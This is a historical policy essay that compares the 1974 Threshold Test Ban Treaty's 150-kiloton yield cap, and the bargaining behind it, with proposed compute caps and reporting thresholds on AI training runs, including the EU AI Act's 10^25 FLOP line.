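# Capping or banning: yield limits on nuclear tests and compute limits on AI training

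## Nuclear tests, AI training runs and the ways to limit them

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device behaves. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Governments have limited nuclear tests by treaty since 1963. Limits on training runs are much newer, and most are still proposals. The best-known exception is the European Union's law, which attaches duties to very large runs but does not forbid any.

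A limit on nuclear tests or AI training runs can be a ban, which forbids all of them, or a cap, which forbids only those above a stated size. The United States and the Soviet Union chose a cap in 1974, when they agreed to stop underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. People who want to restrain AI now face a similar choice between capping the computation used to train a model and prohibiting the most powerful systems.

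### Why states test, and what a kiloton is

States test nuclear weapons mainly to see whether a new design, such as a lighter or more powerful warhead, works before an army depends on it. They also test for reliability, to check that a stockpiled weapon still explodes as intended, and for effects, to find out what blast and radiation do to equipment. Those effects can be unexpected. In 1962 the United States set off a megaton-range device called Starfish at an altitude of 400 kilometers, and the explosion damaged satellites at great distances, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*.

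A test is an experiment, though, and a state can build a bomb without one. The United States had not tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima. So a limit on testing restricts what weapon designers can learn and how confident they can be, but it doesn't limit the number of weapons.

Physicists measure the size of a nuclear explosion, its yield, in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a memoir by Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator of the 1974 agreement, puts the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb at about 21. The agreement's limit is about ten times the Hiroshima yield, which is large, but far below the largest Soviet test of 1961. The National Academies put that test at 57 megatons (57,000 kilotons), about 3,800 times the Hiroshima yield.

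### How the 1963 treaty moved testing underground

Fallout from an American test series in 1954 proved much more dangerous than expected, and public opposition to testing grew into a political force in the United States and abroad. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a complete ban could be verified. They concluded that a network of 160 to 170 staffed land stations and ten ships, together with on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. Political talks on a comprehensive ban opened that October, and the nuclear powers at the time (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) soon stopped testing during the talks.

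Underground tests were difficult to detect. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect, but one deep in rock may leave little more than a tremor, which seismologists then have to tell apart from an earthquake. New American data suggested that the scientists in Geneva had been too optimistic about this by a factor of about two. Other calculations indicated that a country could cheat by testing inside a huge cavity, which would muffle the seismic signal a hundredfold or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed all this as an effort to prevent agreement, while American opponents of a ban treated it as proof that verification was impossible.

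President Eisenhower's government then proposed a draft treaty in early 1960 that was much like a cap. It would have banned tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on the Richter scale. The drafters set the limit where they thought the monitoring instruments would still work. They used magnitude rather than yield because the same yield shakes different kinds of rock by different amounts. The two sides came fairly close to agreeing on this. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that was to settle the remaining points collapsed.

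President Kennedy revived the threshold idea in April 1961, but the talks stalled over inspections. The American draft called for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and within 60 days it carried out 30 atmospheric explosions that released more energy than all earlier tests combined. The United States followed with about 40 in the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, but they still could not agree on a number. Kennedy came down to seven inspections, Khrushchev offered two or three, and neither felt politically secure enough to propose five.

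In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set aside the question of underground tests and finished a treaty in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could monitor those environments with its own equipment. The treaty allows underground tests, provided that no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory.

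The American military strongly preferred this outcome to a comprehensive ban, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after the administration accepted four safeguards, including a vigorous program of underground testing. From then on, the three original parties could lawfully test only underground, with no limit on size. Anyone who wanted further restrictions had to choose between banning all underground tests and banning only the large ones.

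### What a training run is and how to count its compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, usually on text cut into word fragments, or tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats for trillions of tokens. The calculations consist of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of these operations over the run is the model's training compute. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP, even though the two figures look similar.

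For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists the same figure in its list of large models.

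Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days, and cost about $490 million. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. For models whose true compute it knows, these estimates are accurate within a factor of 2.2 on average. In Epoch's database, "confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 and "speculative" means within a factor of 30, which is a wide margin for a number that a law might depend on.

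By convention, training compute includes only the final run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that developing it probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken that record. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites an October New York Times report that its training took nearly 10^27 FLOP.

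| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | New York Times, via Parekh |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | New York Times, via Parekh |

People who want to limit AI care about these numbers because more compute has generally led to more capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the improvement from more compute, power and data as consistent. The best-studied part of this relationship is the "scaling laws" of 2020, which relate the compute used in a run to the model's error at predicting text it has not seen. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cautions that lower error does not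 translate neatly into any particular skill and that the laws hold only while methods and data quality stay fixed. MIRI wants to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Compute is more practical to limit because a developer can estimate it before the run starts and an outsider can check it by monitoring the chips.

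The link between compute and capability has weakened in some cases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers now put much of their effort into improving models after the expensive first stage of training, and that for a time this brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the compute. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That is at most a fifth of the Grok 4 figure from the year before. Compute is still some indication of what a model can do, but a fixed FLOP threshold becomes a less informative measure of capability each year after it is written into a rule.

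Yield measures the explosion itself, whereas training compute measures one input to a model, and the result also depends on how the model is trained. But a training run produces the model, while a nuclear test only tries out a bomb. A limit on training therefore constrains AI models more directly than a limit on testing constrained nuclear arsenals.

### Kinds of limit

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the standard nuclear example of a cap. For AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, well below the compute used to train today's frontier models.

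The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. Its AI counterpart would ban developing superintelligence, however little compute that took. A treaty can forbid nuclear explosions directly because instruments can detect them. Superintelligence is a level of ability, so a rule against it needs an earlier, more measurable sign that a developer is getting close. This is why MIRI's draft relies on a compute cap to stop superintelligence.

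A temporary halt stops an activity for a time, with or without a treaty. In the nuclear field it is usually called a moratorium. Eisenhower's moratorium began as a one-year offer in 1958 and formally lapsed at the end of 1959, but neither superpower tested again until 1961. In AI the usual term is a pause, meaning a halt to development beyond the present frontier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training above a set amount of compute, so a pause can include a cap. Individual companies can also delay training themselves. A commenter in the backslashN discussion cites a large Anthropic run that the company has put off until January 2027.

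A quota limits quantity rather than size. In the early 1960s, American enthusiasts for peaceful nuclear explosions, who hoped for great economic benefits, suggested giving each side an allowance of such blasts under a test ban. The National Academies describe the idea as inherently at odds with a comprehensive ban, since either side could learn something about weapons from any permitted explosion. For AI, Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas on advanced chips, which would limit the total supply of compute but not how any one developer used its share.

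The limit most easily confused with a cap is the reporting threshold. Exceeding it is legal but triggers duties. The 1974 treaty gained thresholds of this kind when the parties rewrote its verification rules before it entered into force in 1990. According to Ifft, the other side could send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, and above 50 it could measure the yield from a hole drilled beside the explosive. A 60-kiloton test was lawful, but the other side could inspect and measure it.

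Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk." Its provider may still train and sell the model, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above that threshold, including GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order set a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

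*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise the European compute threshold to spare local firms the burden. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The rules for models above the threshold became enforceable in August 2026. Amendments to the Act that year postponed separate duties, on "high-risk" uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Steptoe).

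### What a limit permits, legitimizes and constrains

Any of these limits raises three questions, and the 1963 treaty shows why they need separate answers.

The text of a limit mostly shows what it permits. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty permitted underground tests of unlimited size. A compute cap would permit every training run below the cap, including runs that use better methods.

A treaty that limits an activity without banning it may legitimize that activity, helping it secure budgets and staff and giving its supporters a ready answer to critics. The Soviet delegation raised a version of this worry in 1962, when it rejected a limited treaty because testing would continue, but Moscow signed one a year later. Similarly, a company training an AI model just under a compute cap could present the cap as official approval. Legitimacy is hard to measure, and it is easy to blame a treaty for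 something governments would have done anyway.

A limit constrains only if someone does less than they otherwise would have, so a cap set above everyone's plans constrains nobody. The EU's 10^25 FLOP line would have stopped GPT-4 if it had been a cap, but it is a reporting threshold, and dozens of models trained with more compute than that have remained lawful. In 1963, representatives of the American weapons laboratories told the Senate that confining tests to underground shots would limit the technology they could develop. They had an interest in saying so, but their testimony suggests that even a treaty with no limit on underground yield restricted weapons designers.

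## Why the 1974 treaty capped yield instead of banning tests

By 1974 the American and Soviet governments both said publicly that they wanted to end all underground testing, but the treaty they signed that July banned only weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The usual American explanation was that Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to verify a full ban and Moscow would not admit them. Declassified papers support this only in part. The American weapons agencies wanted to keep testing for reasons that had little to do with inspectors, the Soviet government was reluctant to stop while China continued, and the leaders of both countries wanted an agreement to sign.

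### Lodal's four options

In March 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was about to visit Moscow to prepare a summit between President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had recently told Kissinger that Moscow would like to use the summit to do something about nuclear testing. A secret paper, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1974), set out the options. Lodal wrote it for Kissinger's eyes only and outside the normal paper system, so he had little reason to defend the official position.

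Lodal compared a full ban, a cap, an annual quota and a moratorium. He thought a full ban mattered less than it had fifteen years earlier, because the strategic arms talks and the Non-Proliferation Treaty now achieved much of what people had once expected from a ban, including better relations with Moscow. Under a ban the United States would have to give up some new warheads or deploy them untested, and would be somewhat less sure that its existing ones worked. Lodal did not expect serious harm from this. Most American development effort was going into missiles and their accuracy, and an earlier study had found that a full ban would not weaken the country's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union through the 1970s.

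A cap would let most weapons work continue, but tests near the limit would be a problem. Seismic signals vary with direction and with the rock, so one side might exceed the limit by accident, and the other might be unable to tell this from cheating.

A quota on tests would be harder to check than it sounds, because a state can set off several bombs at once, as the United States had done a number of times. Negotiators would therefore have to limit the total seismic magnitude of a year's tests as well as their number, which would give each side a reason to muffle its explosions in soft soil or cavities. A moratorium might improve the atmosphere for talks, but it would begin without inspections, which would make them harder to ask for later. Without an end date, it might also remove the urgency to negotiate a treaty.

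Lodal advised Kissinger not to propose any of these, because there was "not much in it for us." If Kissinger needed an initiative for political reasons, Lodal recommended a cap, which would present fewer verification problems and meet less opposition at home than the alternatives. But he considered a cap "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance." He thought it would be nearly worthless for national security and would not satisfy the politicians who wanted a full ban.

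That verdict is good evidence that officials did not choose a cap for its military effect. It is weaker evidence that they were avoiding a ban they knew was valuable, because Lodal saw no overriding advantage in a ban either.

Kissinger agreed with Lodal on March 20 that a cap made the most sense. The next day Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the State Department's counselor, sent him a second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, which listed possible caps by seismic magnitude. A low cap, at magnitude 4.0, would allow tests of 2 to 20 kilotons, depending on the rock. A middle one, at 4.5, would allow 5 to 50 kilotons. A high one, at 5.75, would allow about 140 kilotons in hard rock. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned that the high cap would be an "international laughing matter" unless the parties also firmly committed to lowering it. The treaty that Nixon signed three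 and a half months later set a cap near the high option, with no schedule for lowering it.

### From a ban to a cap in three days

Brezhnev began by asking for a ban. At his first meeting with Kissinger that March, he suggested that both countries end underground testing by an agreed date, perhaps January 1, 1976, and call on other countries to do the same. If others kept testing, each side would be free to act as it chose. The American notes of the meeting, published by the State Department as a *Memorandum of Conversation*, include Kissinger's replies to other proposals on Brezhnev's long list but no reply to this one.

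By the last meeting of the visit, Brezhnev and Kissinger were discussing a cap. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening, Brezhnev asked Kissinger to consult his military experts and then send proposals about "the threshold." Kissinger promised to do so and suggested that technical experts from both sides meet. It is not clear who first raised the idea of a cap. Nixon later told Brezhnev he understood that the Soviet side had proposed it as a step toward a complete ban. But Kissinger had arrived in Moscow with Lodal's advice to suggest a cap if he needed an initiative.

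Eisenhower had proposed a yield cap in 1960, but the United States had not pushed the idea since 1961, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt. The Soviet government had supported a cap only if both sides also observed an open-ended moratorium on all tests below it. Lodal pointed out that this was essentially a full ban without inspectors.

In 1974 the Soviet side dropped that condition. When Kissinger and Gromyko discussed explosions below the threshold at the summit, Gromyko said that "the sides are free in that area," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Without this change, the two governments would again have been arguing about what was in effect a ban.

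### The dispute over inspections

The two governments did disagree about inspections. In public, the United States supported a full ban but insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government said it would accept a ban if each side relied on its own instruments and satellites. Lodal saw no way to reach a ban unless one side gave in.

By then, though, inspectors had much less to settle. Lodal reported that distant seismometers could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of events equivalent to a normal underground test above 5 kilotons, which left about four doubtful events a year. A country might in theory hide a blast of up to 50 kilotons by testing in soft ground or a cavity, but larger blasts were more likely to be discovered by other means. Tests below 5 kilotons could escape notice, but Lodal thought they would mainly help improve small battlefield weapons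 and would have little strategic effect. He also doubted that the Soviet Union could be confident of hiding every test in the long series that a really new design would need.

An earlier National Security Council paper, in the State Department's published records, acknowledged that the demand for inspections was losing credibility as seismology improved. The Defense Secretary's office, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the warheads, tended to favor openly rejecting a full ban. Their main objection was strategic, and inspections could have addressed only their supporting argument, that the Soviets might test in secret.

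Even so, a Soviet offer of inspections would have made a ban harder to refuse. Lodal expected such an offer to greatly improve a ban's reception in the United States, and he told Kissinger to take a ban much more seriously if Moscow showed any flexibility. He added that if the Soviets accepted a ban, Washington would have to decide whether it was willing to give up testing for little gain. Washington did not have to make that decision while the two sides disagreed about inspectors.

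A cap avoided the dispute because negotiators could set it at a level that distant instruments could monitor. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called this a major attraction, and added in parentheses that the level could also suit the amount of testing the United States wanted to continue.

A cap is, however, harder to check than a ban in one respect. Any nuclear explosion violates a ban, so the other side only has to detect it and show that it wasn't an earthquake, whereas checking a cap also requires measuring the explosion's yield. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected the Soviet Union to test right up to the limit while cautious Americans stayed well below it, which would make the two countries' obligations unequal in practice.

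### What the weapons agencies would tolerate

The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a full ban. They argued that it would damage the American nuclear position and that nobody could verify it at low yields. According to Lodal, they also worried that the weapons laboratories might not remain viable. A full ban would have made it hard for the laboratories to keep their designers, while a 150-kiloton cap still left them plenty of work.

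They opposed a cap for similar reasons and because they thought it was likely to lead to a ban. But they opposed it less than a ban, since some testing would continue, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected them to object least to a high cap.

Their objections mattered because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Lodal expected the initial public reaction to any new limit to be favorable, but thought Senate approval would depend on how strongly the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supported it. He also expected Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of Nixon's agreements with Moscow, to campaign against it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had no doubt that the Senate would approve a middle or high cap.

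By June the agencies were bargaining over terms. According to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a cap at seismic magnitude 5.8, five tests a year above it for a limited period, and a start no earlier than July 1976. They also wanted the treaty to leave room for modernizing American nuclear forces, certifying the weapons already in service and maintaining the technical resources behind them. They gave similar reasons for opposing a ban, but a treaty with a high enough cap could give them most of what they wanted.

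### China and the Soviet offer of a ban

The Soviet government had its own reasons to prefer a cap. China was testing and would not stop. According to Lodal, Soviet officials had privately told the Americans that a full ban could take effect only after all the nuclear powers joined. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* lists an earlier telegram reporting a Soviet disarmament official's "definite views" that China and France had to take part. Lodal believed that the Soviet government also wanted to keep testing to avoid a psychological disadvantage against China.

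He suspected a further motive, since a new American-Soviet limit would put pressure on China, which could not join it in the near term, and would strain Washington's new relationship with Beijing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the March visit, Sonnenfeldt similarly suggested to the NATO allies afterward that the Soviet interest in a full ban might be political, because Moscow probably knew that some countries could not sign. The American side had replied that it would not help to pressure others who were testing.

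Brezhnev's March offer included an escape clause because of China, but China doesn't fully explain why the offer failed. Brezhnev was willing to stop testing first and resume later if others continued. He might have withdrawn the offer if Washington had accepted it, but Washington never did.

Officials disagreed about how much the Soviets wanted a ban. Lodal saw no sign that they were anxious for one. Ifft, who helped to negotiate the treaty, remembers them pressing for a ban and gaining good publicity while the Americans resisted. Both may be right, because as long as the Americans kept refusing, Moscow could get that publicity without having to stop testing.

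### The large tests were mostly done

A cap is easier to accept when weapons designers no longer need the tests it forbids. Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet foreign ministry in the negotiations, later wrote that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, including those for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The United States was also running out of places for very large tests. According to Ifft, explosions in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, and a test of several megatons in Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 1971 had caused a public uproar.

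American officials had once hoped that a limit would keep the Soviet Union from developing small, accurate warheads that could destroy missile silos. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought that by 1974 Soviet designers had probably tested a warhead small enough to do this. They based this partly on how long it takes to perfect a design and start production. The Soviet Union therefore had less to lose from a cap than it had a few years earlier, and the United States had less to gain.

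Large tests were "mostly done" but had not stopped. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and the start of the limit in 1976. Both sides also gave themselves time to finish. Nixon ordered his agencies to plan a program that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons before a cap took effect.

At the summit, Gromyko asked for the cap to take effect on January 1, 1976, the earliest date Nixon had approved. Kissinger held out for a later date, and the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the final bargaining session, Kissinger asked for April 15 and Gromyko offered March 31, the date they settled on.

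### A summit that needed something to sign

In March Brezhnev told Kissinger that Nixon's visit had to be as significant as their two previous summits. Strategic arms were the obvious subject, but a limit on testing was more manageable. The delegations negotiating on strategic arms in Geneva were deadlocked, and Kissinger and Brezhnev could not agree that month on how many missiles each side could equip with multiple warheads.

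Nixon, by then deep in the Watergate scandal, had his own reasons to want a success. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him at the summit that an agreement would give him "a very strong position in public opinion," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. India's first nuclear explosion, that May, had also made the subject more urgent.

The deadline favored a simple agreement. A full ban would have required the two sides to settle their argument about inspectors and decide what to do about peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union wanted to keep using for engineering work. With a cap, they could cover peaceful explosions in a separate treaty and leave the main decision to the leaders. Ifft recalls that the American delegation flew to Moscow for what it had heard would be a few days of "technical discussions" and stayed for five weeks. According to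 Timerbaev, the finished text was on special treaty paper, with a blank space for the yield limit.

Even then Kissinger told the leaders that the two sides probably couldn't complete an agreement during the visit, and suggested signing a protocol on certain details. Brezhnev and his colleagues objected. They wanted an actual agreement, and Kosygin thought the experts could finish it in two days. The summit explains why the governments signed something in July 1974 and helps explain why it was a cap, but not why the cap was 150 kilotons.

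### How the number came down to 150

Nixon had already ordered a review of test policy, which Kissinger began with *National Security Study Memorandum 195*. The Defense and State Departments, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Council staff took part. Shortly before the summit, the review led to a presidential decision, which Kissinger (1974) sent to the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*. Nixon would accept a cap in principle if it was at least 100 kilotons and did not begin before 1976. If the cap was in kilotons rather than seismic magnitude, the Soviet side would have to supply geological data and test only at specified sites. The parties could excuse up to two slight, accidental breaches a year.

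Nixon also told his negotiators to reject a Soviet proposal for two thresholds, with a quota for tests between them. Timerbaev remembers a more elaborate version from the defense ministry and the ministry that built the bombs. As best he could recall, it allowed one or two explosions a year above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down the scale. The American delegation would not discuss specific numbers. The Soviet diplomats also had doubts, because the scheme would need stricter monitoring than their government would accept and it would be hard to explain to the world why a test limit allowed a megaton explosion.

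Like the Soviet ministries, the American agencies wanted exceptions to the cap. Their request for five tests a year above it would also have allowed some of the largest explosions.

The best-known account of the bargaining comes from Timerbaev's diary. At a reception in the American embassy in March 1984, William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, told him that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger had objected sharply that this was too high. By Hyland's account, Kissinger then agreed on 200 with Gromyko, decided that this was still a little too high, and had Nixon propose 150. The Soviet leaders conferred in another room and returned with Brezhnev's agreement. The Soviet interpreter told Timerbaev that Gromyko kept arguing for 200, because the Americans had already accepted it, until Kosygin told him to sit down and listen.

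Timerbaev was not in the room, and Hyland was speaking ten years later. The American notes of the session in which Brezhnev accepted the number have no record of the adjournment or the quarrel, though both could have happened at another meeting. The figure of 600 is especially hard to check. The agencies' written position in June was magnitude 5.8, only slightly above the level that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt equated with 140 kilotons in hard rock. That position may still be compatible with the 600 figure, because the same magnitude means a larger yield in softer rock, and the agencies also wanted some bigger tests.

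Ifft's memories broadly agree with Hyland's account. The American position was moving toward a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, and some of the delegation wanted a higher one. Near the end, Walter Stoessel, the chief negotiator, asked each member for a number. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave lower numbers than the Defense Department.

| When | Whose figure | Limit |
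|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Eisenhower's government | magnitude 4.75 |
| March 1974 | Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's middle option | magnitude 4.5 (5 to 50 kilotons) |
| March 1974 | Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's high option | magnitude 5.75 (about 140 kilotons in hard rock) |
| June 1974 | Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission | magnitude 5.8, plus five larger tests a year for a time |
| 1974 | American military, as Hyland told Timerbaev | 600 kilotons |
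| Before the summit | Nixon's instructions | at least 100 kilotons |
| 1974 | Kissinger and Gromyko, as Hyland told Timerbaev | 200 kilotons |
| July 1974 | The treaty | 150 kilotons |

At the summit, Kissinger said the American proposal was 150 kilotons "and only a single threshold." Brezhnev first complained that the United States obviously would not accept a complete ban. He said the public would take this to mean that the two countries were continuing the arms race and contradicting their own statements. Then he accepted the 150 kilotons and called it "a big concession on our part."

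That was an odd description from a leader who had just asked for zero. It may have been a bargaining phrase, but it also fits Timerbaev's account that the Soviet ministries had wanted much larger tests.

The two sides dropped the rest of the Soviet scheme in the same conversation. Brezhnev said the lower threshold was "immaterial," and Kissinger agreed. Instead of quotas, Brezhnev suggested that each side promise to keep its tests to a minimum. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, explains that the treaty includes such a promise. The treaty gives no number, so each government could decide how many tests were the minimum. Brezhnev also obtained a promise of further talks on a full ban, but without the deadline he wanted.

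### Seismometers or weapons agencies?

The limits of verification do not explain the treaty's cap, which was well above the smallest explosion that instruments could reliably identify. Lodal believed that the United States could verify a cap at magnitude 4.5 "with high confidence," which meant 5 to 50 kilotons depending on the rock. The treaty's cap was between three and thirty times as high. Seismology had also improved greatly since 1960, which should have allowed a lower cap, but American proposals had risen from magnitude 4.75 under Eisenhower to the 5.8 that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission now wanted.

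A higher cap does little to solve the problem that an explosion is harder to measure than to identify, though a defender of the verification argument could say that negotiators needed the margin for error. Kissinger told Gromyko that a yield estimate could vary by a factor of two or three at a site for which the Americans lacked geological data. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two is about as ambiguous at 150 kilotons as at 50. Better data would help more, and the two sides agreed to exchange it.

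The weapons agencies' preferences explain the level of the cap better than fear of Soviet cheating does. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to suggest either no figure or a very high one until the policy review was complete and the bureaucracy had reached some consensus. Nixon then required a cap of at least 100 kilotons, set no maximum, and told the agencies to finish their essential larger tests first. An official worried mainly about Soviet cheating would have had little reason to insist on a minimum.

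Still, the 150-kiloton cap gave the agencies less than they asked for. They lost their five larger tests a year and, if Hyland was right, a much higher cap. The American side could also have gone lower, since Nixon had approved anything down to 100. Kissinger seems to have wanted a number that would not embarrass the two governments, and Gromyko, by Hyland's account, would have preferred a higher one. The agencies' wish to keep testing ruled out a ban or a low cap, and the leaders chose from the remaining range for political reasons.

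Verification better explains why the treaty set a cap instead of a ban than why it set the cap at 150 kilotons. The dispute over inspections made a ban very hard to negotiate in 1974, and would have even if the laboratories had been indifferent. But it would not have prevented a lower cap, such as 50 kilotons.

The two sides could also have planned to lower the cap as their instruments improved. The American draft provided for a review after five years, and Kissinger suggested wording that would allow the yield limit to move only downward. Gromyko called this wording "a kind of mine planted under the agreement" and asked him to remove it. Kissinger said he had included it because the Soviets wanted a complete ban. He agreed to delete it, saying it was "not a matter of principle," since either side could still raise the question at the review.

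## How weapons work continued beneath the 150-kiloton cap

Neither country had ratified the treaty when the limit took effect in March 1976. Both governments promised to observe the limit anyway, and the treaty entered into force nearly fifteen years later. During those years, American laboratories completed several warheads with yields at least twice the cap. Soviet designers presumably did similar work, but most of the public evidence is American.

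### Testing at reduced yield

In a modern strategic warhead, a fairly small fission explosion, the trigger, sets off a much larger main stage. Using only public information, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) estimated in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* that American triggers typically yield less than 15 kilotons, a tenth of the cap. Designers could therefore still test the trigger of even their largest warhead at full strength. For the main stage, they could test a version of the warhead altered to release less energy, compare the result with their computer models, and calculate how the full version would perform.

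In March 1974, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that a cap would hinder but not prevent improvements to weapons with yields above it, because designers could test some improvements at lower yields. They also expected that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable under even the lowest cap they considered.

Weapons designers were used to calculating a warhead's performance from a smaller test. George Miller, a longtime weapons scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the military almost never received a weapon that had been tested in the way it was meant to be used. He explains that experts certified a warhead by considering all the evidence and stating their confidence in the weapon. The evidence included nuclear tests, calculations, nonnuclear experiments and the margin between normal operation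 and failure. Nuclear tests were often not the most important part. Scientists could infer a test's total yield and a few other broad features from instrument readings, but they could rarely tell why a device had behaved as it did.

Miller was answering a critic who wants the United States to resume testing, so he had a reason to play down what tests can do. But he had described certification in much the same way in 1987, when his laboratory was arguing for more tests. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that a weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, that nobody could test it under every condition, and that assessing it depended mainly on scientific judgment.

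Data from reduced-yield tests become less useful as the yield falls, and Miller trusts calculation only for designs that resemble ones already tested. In 1976 American designers had hundreds of earlier tests to draw on, including many above the new cap. The cap therefore hindered a designer who was adapting an old warhead less than one who was trying a large and unfamiliar design.

### New warheads above the cap

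The *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, an unofficial reference work, describes the American arsenal in 1983. Its chapter *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* lists the W78, a 335-kiloton missile warhead that entered service in 1979, and the W80, a cruise missile warhead that entered service in 1981. It gives the W80's yield as 200 kilotons, but later public estimates are closer to 150, so the W80 may not have exceeded the cap.

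*A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987), an article in *Science*, compares two later warheads with older ones. It gives the W87 twice the yield of the original Minuteman III warhead, which the *Databook* puts at 170 kilotons, so the W87's yield was roughly 340 kilotons. The W88 had about ten times the yield of the Poseidon warhead, which was 40 to 50 kilotons, or roughly 400 to 500 kilotons. The other large new weapon was the B83, a bomb in the megaton range.

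| Warhead | Carried by | Entered service | Approximate yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W78 | Minuteman III missile | 1979 | 335 |
| W80 | Air-launched cruise missile | 1981 | 150 to 200 |
| B83 | Bombers | 1983 | 1,200 |
| W87 | MX missile | 1986 | 300 to 340 |
| W88 | Trident II submarine missile | about 1990 | 400 to 500 |

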